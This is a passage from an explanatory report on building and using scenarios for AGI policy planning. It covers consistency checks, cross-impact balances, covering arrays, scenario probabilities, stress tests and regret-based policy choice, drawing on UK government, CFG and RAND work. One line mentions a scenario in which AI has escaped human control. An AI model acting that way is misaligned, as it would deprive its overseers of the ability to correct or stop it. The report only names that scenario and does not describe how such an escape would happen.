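The vote then removed eight futures that had passed the check. Voting for contrast makes sense, because a planner learns little from two similar scenarios. But people who vote for interesting futures may pass over dull ones that are more likely.

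The office calls its two-valued axes an unrealistic simplification that it needed to narrow down the list. It put the detail back afterwards, and three of the five finished scenarios have a middle score on at least one axis. Two values that clash at the extremes may be compatible in the middle. For instance, it is hard to imagine very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, but easy to imagine fairly capable AI with patchy use. So a planner who removes a combination because its extremes clash may also lose a milder version worth keeping.

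The sixth axis in the 2026 edition doubles the number of combinations to 64. The Government Office for Science also added *Augmented Growth*, a scenario with entirely new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Checking pairs could not have shown whether the set was balanced, because it only tests whether each future makes sense by itself.

### How CFG went from 512 combinations to ten endings

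CFG started from nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations. It looked for conflicts among triplets of answers as well as pairs, because three answers can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. The café owner might be able to afford any two of a second barista, a new oven and Sunday opening, but not all three. The nine parameters give 672 triplets of answers, more than the number of full combinations, so checking every triplet would save no work. CFG used its judgement to find the conflicts that mattered and published four exclusions.

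| What CFG ruled out | Its reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no method for scalable alignment | AI would be less capable, so misalignment would matter less |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Possible, but futures with misuse matter more for policy |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a safety agreement | The two cannot both be true |
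| An escalating US–China race without automated AI research | Governments would probably not make AI such a high security priority |

These exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Without the two exclusions that concern alignment and open-weight models, 336 would remain. CFG dropped those 126 futures because it considered them less relevant, not because it thought they were impossible.

Excluding harmless open-weight models could mislead a government that is deciding whether to ban such models. To see what people would lose under a ban, the government needs a future in which open models are widely used and do little damage. If it tests the ban only in futures with large-scale misuse, the ban will look better than it should. The published coding of this exclusion also contradicts the explanation. It rules out powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, which is the dangerous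 case CFG wanted to keep. The error may affect only the write-up, since the finished ending *Decentralised Mayhem* is about misuse of an open-weight model.

The alignment exclusion removes the answer "no", so every remaining future without automated research has a known method for aligning AI that humans can no longer judge. Oddly, CFG's scenario *Plateau*, in which AI runs into technical limits, would then include a solution to one of the hardest problems in AI safety. CFG presumably meant that the question hardly matters in such a world. Ritchey handles cases like this by adding a value such as "not relevant" to the driver.

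Whether the front-runner exclusion makes sense depends on what a narrow lead means. CFG originally defined it as a lead of less than a year. An American front-runner would contradict that definition, so the exclusion makes sense unless the front-runner is Chinese. But CFG explains the exclusion using its reversed wording, a lead of at least a year. Under that wording, the exclusion would remove futures in which one American company is well ahead of all its rivals, at home and in China, even though those futures are not contradictory.

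CFG rules out a race without automated research, which conflicts, at least in spirit, with the British scenario *Open Frontier*. In that scenario, AI progress slows, and AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Yet tensions are high, the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and there is conflict in East Asia. CFG assumes that governments race because AI has become powerful, but in *Open Frontier* conflict comes first and disrupts the supply of chips, which slows AI progress. Governments could also start racing because they expect automated research, years before anyone achieves it.

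The two organisations do not strictly contradict each other. CFG's test for automated research requires only a threefold speed-up, which the AI in *Open Frontier* might provide. Its test for a race requires large government projects, which the British scenario does not mention. Even so, the exclusion looks too strong. Rating the combination "possible but unlikely", the middle grade, would have kept tense futures with mediocre AI on the list.

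CFG deserves credit for publishing its exclusions, because outsiders can find such problems only when they know what a planner removed and why. Ritchey advises planners to record their reason for each judgement as they make it, since they will soon forget.

CFG next grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, separating those whose differences would change the decisions policymakers face. One archetype had automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Of the 210 combinations, 24 share those three answers but differ from each other in other ways, such as whether open-weight models are powerful. CFG did not write separate scenarios for differences that left the basic story unchanged.

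Exclusions cut the number of futures by a factor of about 2.4, and grouping cut it by a further factor of about 21. Later changes came from outside the grid. Twenty experts reviewed the drafts, and their comments led CFG to add a long stand-off as an alternative to war in *Arms Race*, a difference that none of the nine parameters covers. CFG also wrote a new ending for another scenario in response to the success of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

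CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five core scenarios with two endings each. It introduces them by two parameters, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, so readers start from something close to a four-box matrix, which is easier to remember than nine parameters. The other seven still matter, but readers have to look for them in the stories.

Both organisations kept about 41% of their combinations after the consistency check (13 of 32 and 210 of 512). According to Ritchey, most morphological studies keep between 1% and 10%, but studies of the distant future often keep many more because little can be ruled out with confidence. For AGI, a consistency check can remove some inconsistent combinations, but planners will still have to choose most of the final set by other means.

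### Adding up the pushes

A consistency check records whether two values can coexist, but not whether one makes the other more likely. *Cross-impact balances*, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, accounts for these influences. It originated in a study of the liberalisation of European electricity markets. Experts score how strongly each value of a driver promotes or hinders each value of the other drivers, usually from −3 to +3. A computer then searches for combinations in which the values support one another.

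A computer helps because people cannot keep all the influences among many factors in mind at once. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, points out that ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, about half of which typically matter. If each factor has three possible values, there are about 59,000 combinations. Psychological research suggests people can reliably handle at most seven interacting items, and probably fewer.

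To test a scenario, the computer calculates a score for every value of every driver:

score of a value = sum of the pushes it receives from the values chosen for the other drivers

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a scenario is consistent if the chosen value of each driver scores at least as high as that driver's other values.

A small example with invented scores shows how this works for labour, regulation (rules on the use of AI) and redistribution. Each row shows how one value of a driver affects the values of the other two drivers.

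| Pushes from... | Complements | Substitutes | Loose rules | Strict rules | Small redistribution | Large redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI complements workers | | | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| AI substitutes for workers | | | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| Loose rules | −2 | +2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Strict rules | +2 | −2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Small redistribution | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | | |
| Large redistribution | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 | | |

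The reasoning behind the scores is that job losses create demand for both payments and protective rules. Strict rules keep people in their jobs. Large payments reduce the pressure for strict rules because they make voters more relaxed about automation. They also make some people less willing to work for low pay, which gives firms another reason to automate. In this example, regulation affects redistribution only through its effect on jobs.

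In one scenario, AI substitutes for workers, rules are loose and redistribution is large. Substitution scores +3 (+2 from loose rules and +1 from large redistribution), while complementarity scores −3. Loose rules score +1 (−1 from substitution and +2 from large redistribution), while strict rules score −1. Large redistribution scores +2 (from substitution), while small redistribution scores −2. Each chosen value scores higher than its alternative, so the scenario is consistent. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives the following results.

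| Labour | Rules | Redistribution | Drivers whose chosen value loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Loose | Large | None: consistent |
| Complements | Strict | Small | None: consistent |
| Substitutes | Loose | Small | Rules, redistribution |
| Substitutes | Strict | Large | Labour, rules |
| Substitutes | Strict | Small | Labour, redistribution |
| Complements | Loose | Small | Labour, rules |
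| Complements | Loose | Large | Labour, redistribution |
| Complements | Strict | Large | Rules, redistribution |

Only two futures are consistent. In one, machines take many of the jobs and the government pays people an income. In the other, strict rules protect jobs, so there is little demand for such payments.

### What an inconsistent scenario can still tell a planner

The six other futures could still happen. Substitution with loose rules and small redistribution resembles *Transformation Economy*, and a check of pairs would probably keep it. It fails here because displaced workers would demand help and a government would eventually respond. But the country could spend several painful years in that future first, and a ministry would want to plan for them.

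The government's own policies also need separate treatment. In a policy-off scenario, the ministry keeps rules loose and redistribution small, and lets only the labour market respond. Substitution then gets +2 from the loose rules and −1 from the small redistribution, for a total of +1, against −1 for AI complementing workers. The future that failed the full test is therefore the right policy-off scenario. The ministry can then change one policy at a time. If it keeps redistribution large, the only consistent future has loose rules and substitution. If it keeps rules strict, AI complements workers and redistribution stays small. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of Weimer-Jehle's research group in Stuttgart, lists this kind of intervention analysis among the method's uses.

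The order of events can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a country starts with loose rules, small redistribution and AI that complements workers, roughly the position in 2026. In the example, both the labour market and the rules are under pressure to change. If parliament tightens the rules first, the country settles into the scenario with protected jobs. If firms replace workers first and the government responds with large payments, it settles into the other stable scenario. If all three drivers keep adjusting at the same time, the country cycles through the same combinations and never settles.

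A list of consistent futures leaves out these routes, so planners still have to write them into the stories. *Polyscene* (2026) instead builds each scenario as a sequence of events caused by particular actors.

The results also depend heavily on scores that nobody can measure. In the example, the labour market influences the rules with a strength of 1, or "weak". If an expert raised that to 2, some scores would tie, but both futures would remain consistent. At 3, or "strong", no future would be consistent. Job losses would bring strict rules even when payments were large, strict rules would restore the jobs, and parliament would then relax the rules, repeating the cycle endlessly.

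Supporters of the method compare it with predictions in psychology, where simple formulas have tended to beat the judgement of experts discussing a case. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because psychologists could find out whether a patient recovered or an offender committed another crime, and use the results to improve their formulas. Nobody can yet check a score for how AGI affects regulation. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

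It also takes more work than a consistency check. For five drivers with two values each, experts would give 80 scores instead of answering 40 questions, because influence can run in both directions. The extra effort seems worthwhile when a ministry wants to know why a future would last or how a policy might change it. Checking pairs is enough if the ministry only wants to remove impossible futures.

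Averaging experts' scores can hide disagreement between them. Weimer-Jehle describes an alternative in which planners analyse each expert's scores separately and keep the scenarios that are consistent for a minimum number of experts. If half the experts gave the labour market's push on regulation a 1 and the other half gave it a 3, each of the two stable futures would be consistent for only half of them. The ministry would then know that its scenarios depended on how strongly voters react to job losses, and could look for evidence on this before writing any stories.

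## How much of the future a small set covers

More futures pass a consistency check than anyone can write up, so planners choose a small set. They often hope it will "bound" the uncertainty. They may mean that it includes both ends of every driver's range, that it shows every combination that matters, or that the real future will probably resemble one of the scenarios.

A set can meet two of these goals and fail the other. The café owner put a 45% chance on a tram with full offices, 45% on no tram with empty offices, and 5% on each mixed outcome. The two likelier scenarios alone would cover both ends of both drivers and 90% of the probability, but they would leave out the tram with empty offices, which could be her worst case.

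### Every pairing in six scenarios

Two scenarios can show both ends of any number of drivers if one takes the low value of each driver and the other takes the high value. With two values for each of the five AGI drivers, there are 40 possible pairings of values from different drivers, and two such scenarios show only 20 of them. For example, they might show high growth only alongside open conflict.

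The pairs of conditions that a small set of scenarios leaves out matter because a policy can withstand either condition alone but fail when both occur. A government might be able to afford a basic income during mass job losses or during a war, but not during both at once.

Engineers who test circuits face a similar problem, since they cannot try every combination of inputs. They can use a *covering array*, a table in which each row is a test, each column is an input, and every pairing of values for any two inputs appears in at least one row. For planners, the rows are scenarios and the columns are drivers. If each driver has two possible values, the largest number of drivers that *m* scenarios can cover in this way is the number of ways to choose ⌊*m*/2⌋ − 1 items from *m* − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved this in 1973, and *Structures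 and Lower Bounds for Binary Covering Arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) sets out the result.

| Scenarios | Most drivers for which they can show every pairing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |

Five drivers therefore need six scenarios. Four are too few, even though each scenario contains ten pairings and there are 40 to show. With four, every pairing would have to appear exactly once, so each driver would have to take one value in two scenarios and the other value in the remaining two. Four scenarios can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a fourth driver would have to repeat one of these divisions, and two drivers with the same division always change together. Six scenarios can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and any two of these divisions produce all four pairings, so the limit rises to ten drivers.

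The six scenarios below include all 40 pairings for the AGI drivers, using a construction that Choi and colleagues describe. Each driver's value in scenario 1 appears in exactly two of the other five scenarios, and no two drivers have the same two scenarios.

| Scenario | Growth | Conflict | AI and workers | Regulation | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Absent | Substitutes | Loose | Large |
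| 2 | High | Open | Substitutes | Strict | Small |
| 3 | Low | Open | Substitutes | Loose | Small |
| 4 | Low | Absent | Complements | Loose | Small |
| 5 | Low | Absent | Complements | Strict | Large |
| 6 | High | Open | Complements | Strict | Large |

All six scenarios could make reasonable stories. Scenario 4 is fairly close to 2026, scenario 3 resembles *Transformation Economy* with a war added, and scenario 6 could be a war economy with full employment and high taxes. A planner who had ruled out the combination of high growth and open conflict would have to replace scenarios 2 and 6. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) notes that mathematicians also study covering arrays with forbidden pairs.

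Six scenarios would also be enough to show every pairing of values for CFG's nine parameters. Adding a middle value to each of the five AGI drivers would raise the number needed to 11, according to Kokkala and colleagues. A policy might fail only when three conditions coincide, such as mass job losses, a war and a government that refuses to raise taxes. Choi and colleagues show that ten scenarios can include every combination of three conditions for five two-valued drivers, and 12 can do so for up to 11 drivers.

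### What the British sets leave out

The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, so outsiders can check what its sets cover. These are the 2023 scores. A high score for access means AI is widely available.

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI "Wild West"* | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *Unpredictable Advanced AI* | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
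| *AI Disappoints* | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| *AI Disrupts the Workforce* | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

No scenario scores above 3 on cooperation, so the set omits the upper end of that axis. Scores for access and safety are almost perfectly opposed. Both scenarios with wide access have poor safety, and all three with restricted access have good safety. An official who used this set to decide whether to restrict open models would have seen restrictions and safety go together every time, without learning whether one caused the other.

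The Government Office for Science scored its 2026 scenarios on six axes.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *Open Frontier* | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| *Augmented Growth* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Transformation Economy* | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| *Take-Off* | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

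The new set separates access from security better, because *Take-Off* combines restricted access with very poor security. It also includes both ends of every axis, if the text is right to give *Augmented Growth* a 5 for cooperation. The description of that scenario's chart puts the score at around 4, which would again leave the upper end of cooperation empty. The text and chart description also differ on security in *Slow Burn*, which is 4 in the text and around 5 in the chart description.

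Five scenarios can include every pairing of high and low scores for at most four drivers, so neither set could have included them all. If scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the 2023 set includes 24 of its 40 pairings and the 2026 set includes 34 of its 60. The office may have found some of the missing combinations implausible, but a sixth scenario would have made it possible to include them all.

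In the 2026 set, capability and displacement tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.76 (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Because people chose these five scenarios, the correlation is not evidence that more capable AI displaces more workers. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption. It also says legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption and job losses low even if AI became very capable, but none of the five scenarios shows this. The nearest is *Augmented Growth*, but its capability is only moderate and its adoption is high.

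The most serious gap is that no scenario has governments cooperating while AI replaces large numbers of workers. Both scenarios with a displacement score of 4 or 5 have a cooperation score of 1. Britain might need such cooperation to tax AI companies according to their sales in each country, and would need the revenue most when displacement was high. A department could fill this gap by rewriting *Transformation Economy* with a cooperation score of 4.

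*Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* also both have a few dominant developers and high adoption. If a retraining programme failed in these two scenarios and succeeded in the other three, officials could not tell whether the cause was job losses, market concentration or weak cooperation. To find out, they would need a scenario that changed one of these and kept the others the same.

Using only part of a set widens such gaps. The Department of Health and Social Care based its own exercise on *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* because it assumed advanced AI. Adoption scores at least 4 in all three, so unless the department changed this when it adapted them, its exercise included no future in which very capable AI spread slowly through hospitals.

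### A scenario has to stand for a region

If each of the five AGI drivers were equally likely to take either of its two values, independently of the others, each of the 32 combinations would have a probability of about 3%. The six scenarios that together show every pairing would have a combined probability of only 19%, so the real future would probably match none of them exactly.

Each scenario therefore has to represent a group of similar futures. One simple rule is to count a future as covered if it differs from at least one scenario on no more than one driver. The table compares the six scenarios with a pair that are opposite to each other on every driver.

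| | Two opposite scenarios | Six scenarios that show every pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of drivers shown | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pairings shown | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Chance that the future matches one exactly | 6% | 19% |
| Chance that it differs in at most one driver | 38% | 81% |

A difference in one driver can still be decisive. For the supermarket chain, a new tax on capital barely changed workers' income when growth was slow, but raised it by a third when growth was fast. One scenario could represent both tax policies under slow growth, but fast growth would need a separate scenario for each. The boundaries of a region should therefore depend on the decision being made. A set that covers most of the future for a supermarket might cover much less of it for a defence ministry.

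### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Korinek is unusual in giving probabilities for his scenarios. In December 2023, he put each of his three above 10% and asked policymakers to have teams of experts update the probabilities regularly. His slides in *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), from JVI, a training institute in Vienna, repeat the figure ten months later but date the fastest scenario to "within 3-5 years" instead of within five. Because 10% is a minimum for each scenario, the three together are only certain to have a little over 30%. The rest could belong to the same three scenarios or to futures outside the set, such as the bout of automation he later modelled.

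Most organisations give no probabilities for their scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside the scope of its work. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but chose to focus on the decisions that could lead to each future. Korinek gave no probabilities for the three scenarios he and his colleagues published in 2026.

Scenarios often overlap, which makes it hard to say how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, and possibly to move from one to another. *Slow Burn*, for example, has no clear probability until someone decides which futures count as *Slow Burn*.

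In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030 and asked respondents for the probability that each description would fit best. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses every freelance software engineer. Because respondents judged the best fit overall, the three scenarios covered every future, including those in which AI progressed quickly in software and slowly in robotics. The average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance and moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

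A set of scenarios can cover most of the probability and still leave out the extremes. In the same survey, economists typically forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% by 2030. A planner who wanted to cover only what most economists expect could leave out double-digit growth, although the survey found much more uncertainty about growth under rapid progress than in general. A finance ministry should probably include double-digit growth anyway, because preparing for 3.5% would leave it badly unprepared for 15%.

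Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. A set of scenarios that varied only the speed of AI progress would therefore miss most of the disagreement. The British set partly avoids this because it has two scenarios with slow progress and two with continued progress. But it has only one with a take-off, in which AI has escaped human control and states are in an arms race.

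### Stories can inflate probabilities

Writing scenarios can also distort people's sense of what is likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and co-author of the Karger survey, tested this in earlier research on political experts (summarised in Econlib, 2006). He asked them to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%, which is impossible if only one of the outcomes can happen.

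The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was strongest among specialists Tetlock called "foxes", who are open to many ideas and usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The hedgehogs dismissed the strange possibilities, which helped their accuracy in this case.

According to Tetlock, this happens because adding detail makes each story more vivid and the alternatives harder to keep in mind. But each added detail also makes the story less likely. Suppose the café owner sees a 50% chance that the tram opens, a 90% chance that the offices then fill, a 60% chance that full offices make rents double, and a 50% chance that doubled rents bring a coffee chain next door. The whole story then has a probability of about 14% (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). It may feel more convincing than the claim that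 the tram will open, although it is much less likely.

Leaving out the numbers does not solve this problem, because an official who spends a day imagining *Take-Off* may leave thinking it more likely even if nobody asks for a percentage. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards solves only part of it. Dividing by 1.58 would turn a 30% estimate into 19% and make the total 100%, but it would reduce every estimate by the same proportion, even if one vivid story had caused most of the excess.

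It is better to divide up the possible futures first, as Karger and colleagues did, assign probabilities that add up to 100%, and only then write the stories. If planners change a probability after reading a story, they can ask what new evidence it contained. Tetlock's results support this precaution, though they concern political forecasts. They do not show that scenarios lead to worse decisions, because someone who overestimates a danger may still prepare for it better than someone who never considered it.

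### How quickly the ends go out of date

A set of scenarios can also cover less of the future as time passes after publication. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science described the lowest level of AI capability it considered plausible for 2030. AI at that level would support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so in mathematics it had already passed the minimum described for 2030.

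The office also describes three paths for AI capability, and what AI can do in mathematics in late 2026 already fits the middle one. Under slow progress, its examples of fields where AI outperforms experts in 2030 are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It includes mathematics only if rapid progress continues.

The rest of the lower end, including AI's difficulty with longer, open-ended tasks, may still be plausible. A mathematical proof is unusually easy to check, whereas a hospital may wait years to find out whether reorganising its wards worked. The office could update this end to say that AI makes breakthroughs where a computer can check the answer, but not elsewhere. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both have a capability score of 1 and describe AI as limited at producing new insights, so both would need the same change. A research funding agency would need the updated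 version immediately, while a department planning social care could probably keep using the old one for some time.

Earlier sets had the same problem. The Government Office for Science warned that parts of its 2023 set might soon be dated, but did not publish it until April 2025. CFG warns that the expected path of AI can change substantially in even one or two months. It added the latest events to its scenarios only in the last rounds of review, and did not organise another round of outside comments.

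Planners can notice such changes sooner if the scenarios contain numbers. CFG assumes that the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest, and that growth then slows in every scenario. If computing power only doubled in the first year, planners would know immediately that growth was below the scenarios' range. A qualitative milestone, such as AI starting to "drive breakthroughs", is harder to date.

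One end of an axis can become outdated before the other. AI capability rarely falls, so new evidence usually rules out the low end first. Cooperation can rise or fall, and a treaty or a blockade could make either end of that axis outdated within a week.

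## Testing policies against the set

Once a government has a set of scenarios, it can test its policies against them. The Government Office for Science suggests that departments use its 2026 set to see how a policy would perform in each future and how it would have to change. They can also test existing plans against unexpected shocks. For either use, it tells policy teams to ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

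### Stress tests, shocks and working backwards

A *stress test* examines how one policy would perform in every scenario. Suppose a ministry plans to retrain 100,000 people a year for office jobs, on two-year courses. The programme might fare as follows in the five British scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to the programme | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| *Slow Burn* | AI displaces workers only in certain sectors and roles, so many places stay empty | Fund places according to demand |
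| *Open Frontier* | Courses fill up, and the skills are still useful when people finish | Offer more places |
| *Augmented Growth* | Employers create many new roles and hire most of the trainees | Let employers help choose the subjects |
| *Transformation Economy* | AI takes over much of the office work people are training for | Train people for care or construction instead |
| *Take-Off* | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work before many trainees finish | Pay people an income instead |

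The weak point is the length of the courses, because in two of the five scenarios many of the jobs disappear before people finish training for them. Six-month courses, with a yearly review of the subjects, would limit the damage in those two scenarios and do little harm in the other three. Few policies pass or fail a stress test outright, so the test is most useful when it leads to a change like this.

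A *shock test* adds a sudden event to a scenario. For example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day and uses AI to decide who needs treatment first, and a cyberattack shuts the AI down for a week. If the hospital uses it for 10% of patients, as it might in *Slow Burn*, staff have to assess 700 extra people. If it uses AI for 80%, as it might in *Transformation Economy*, they have to assess 5,600, and many of the nurses who used to do this work have left. Planners who tried the shock only in *Slow Burn* would conclude that the hospital could cope.

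In backcasting, the ministry works back from a future it wants. Say the aim is that by 2032, anyone who loses a job to AI receives a replacement income within a month. The payment system then has to work nationally by 2031, which requires a regional trial in 2030. Before the trial, the tax office needs payroll data that show job losses within days, and parliament has to pass a law by 2028 allowing the office to receive them. The ministry would therefore have to start drafting the law in 2027.

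Scenarios can show where a timetable produced by backcasting would fail. In *Transformation Economy*, large job losses begin in 2029, two years before the national system is ready. The ministry could speed up the work or prepare a cruder payment it could introduce within weeks.

### What players did in RAND's games

Officials can judge on paper how a policy would fare, as in a stress test, or they can play a game in which they have to make the decisions themselves, usually with too little time and against players with different goals. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), a RAND report, brings together observations from 26 tabletop games about AI and economic disruption. RAND ran the games between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. They used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society.

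They belong to a series of "Day After" games, a format RAND developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s. In the original version, players dealt with a crisis set in the future, then returned to the present and discussed what the government should have done beforehand. This resembles backcasting, except that the players work back from a future they want to avoid.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might be inadequate. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. They also collected the capabilities and ready-made plans that players thought a government would need when public trust, economic stability and technical control might all collapse.

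The games are better evidence about which tools are missing than about how fast AGI would displace workers. The designers wrote the disruption into the scenarios, so it is not surprising that players in 26 games worried about it. Repeating a scenario shows whether different people react to it in the same way, but provides no new evidence about the labour market. Both scenarios also involve serious disruption, so they cannot show whether the tools players asked for would be wasteful in a milder future.

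Researchers can still check some of what players notice. If a player says that no agency has the legal power to pay emergency benefits within a month, a lawyer can quickly find out whether that is true. RAND could also learn more by giving half of the groups a milder version of the crisis. If players in those groups also said that existing tools were inadequate, the problem would probably be the tools. If they did not, the severity of the original scenario would explain much of the result.

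### Choosing by regret

After testing several policies, a ministry still has to choose between them. Suppose it can afford only one of three: retraining, income support that rises with unemployment, or a large fixed payment to everyone. It scores each policy in three scenarios, in which AI changes the economy modestly, substantially or extremely. The scores are invented.

| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
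|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 6 | −20 |
| Income support | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed payment | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Each policy is best in one scenario. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy there. In the extreme scenario, retraining scores −20 and the fixed payment scores 10, so retraining has a regret of 30.

| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret | Largest without the extreme scenario |
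|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Income support | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed payment | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the ministry wants to minimise its largest possible regret, it chooses income support. If the scenario team had left out the extreme scenario, the ministry would have chosen retraining, even though the policies and their scores in the other scenarios would have been the same. The people who decided which scenarios to write would in effect have decided the policy.

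Assigning rough probabilities to the scenarios makes the choice of policy depend less on which scenarios are in the set. If the modest and substantial scenarios are equally likely, retraining has the highest average score only when the probability of the extreme scenario is below about 4%, and the fixed payment only when it is above about 41%. Income support scores highest between those values, so two officials who put the probability at 10% and 35% should both choose it, despite their considerable disagreement about AI.

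The winning policy also depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes that the government buy every data centre in the country, and the ministry scores this at −20, 0 and 15. The proposal would lose, because its largest regret is 30. But it raises the best score in the extreme scenario from 10 to 15, which raises the largest regret of income support to 10. The largest regret of the fixed payment is still 8, so the fixed payment now wins. This is a known weakness of choosing by regret, and planners can guard against it by removing options that have no chance of being chosen and checking whether the winner changes.

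### Finding the futures where a policy fails

Planners can search for the futures in which a policy fails instead of relying on a scenario team to include them. Robust decision-making, the RAND method behind the XLRM scheme, starts with a policy and a computer model. Analysts run the model thousands of times with different assumptions and mark the runs in which the policy fails. They then look for a short description of what the failures have in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. That description becomes the scenario, which analysts use to improve the policy before testing it again.

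In an example small enough to check by hand, a retraining programme fails if AI displaces more than twice as many workers as there are new openings, because most trainees then can't find a job. Displacement and openings each range from 1% to 10% of the workforce in whole percentage points. Testing every combination takes 100 runs, and the programme fails in 20 of them.

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert (2010), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, judge a description of the failures partly by its coverage and density. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the description includes. *Density* is the share of the included runs that are failures.

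| Description | Runs included | Failures included | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of 5% or more, openings of 2% or less | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% |
| Displacement of 5% or more, openings of 3% or less | 18 | 16 | 89% | 80% |
| Displacement of 3% or more, openings of 4% or less | 32 | 20 | 63% | 100% |

The middle description seems the most useful because it captures most of the failures and only two successes. A planner could use it to write a story about a country where AI displaces at least one worker in 20 and few new jobs appear. If the model also varied economic growth, and failures were equally common at every growth rate, the planner could leave growth out of the description. The search therefore helps planners choose drivers as well as scenarios.

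RAND analysts used this approach with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly in futures that combined much less rain, unexpectedly large cuts to imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. Planners could use this combination to identify when they would need another source of water more precisely than if they had considered only the general danger of drought.

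Scenario discovery still depends on human judgement. In the retraining example, failures in 20 runs out of 100 do not mean a 20% chance of failure, because nobody has shown that the runs are equally likely. The number of failures also depends on the ranges the planner chose. If the planner had assumed that AI would displace at most 2% of workers, no run would have failed.

For AGI, the hardest part is finding a suitable model. The Anthropic Institute's comes closest. Testing five values for each of its seven inputs would take 78,125 runs, which a computer could manage. Korinek and colleagues have already run the model with the answers of thousands of survey respondents. A ministry could represent retraining by making it easier for workers in the model to find jobs outside their own group. But it would have to add the costs of its programmes and the possibility that layoffs reduce spending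 and cause more layoffs. It would also have to decide what counts as failure, for example unemployment above 8% for more than a year.

Economists disagree about the equations too, so a ministry should repeat the search with rival models. If retraining failed in the same conditions in all of them, the result would be fairly convincing. If it failed only in models where machines could eventually do every task, the ministry would know that its policy depended on that disputed assumption. Conflict is harder to include, because no reliable equation predicts whether China would blockade Taiwan. Planners could run the economic model once with normal chip supplies and once without them, and use a game to explore how leaders might behave.

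### Policies for every scenario, or one for each

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two researchers at Google DeepMind, compares eleven real economic policies in roughly this way. It considers how much agency and democratic power each policy would give people, how well it would protect their welfare, how feasible it is, and how durable it would be across scenarios.

It makes sense to judge durability and feasibility separately. A worldwide tax on AI profits might raise money in every scenario, but enough governments might never agree to it. Longer unemployment benefits could pass parliament in weeks but become unaffordable if most people lost their jobs. Averaging the two scores could rate these policies equally, even though a government would face different problems with each.

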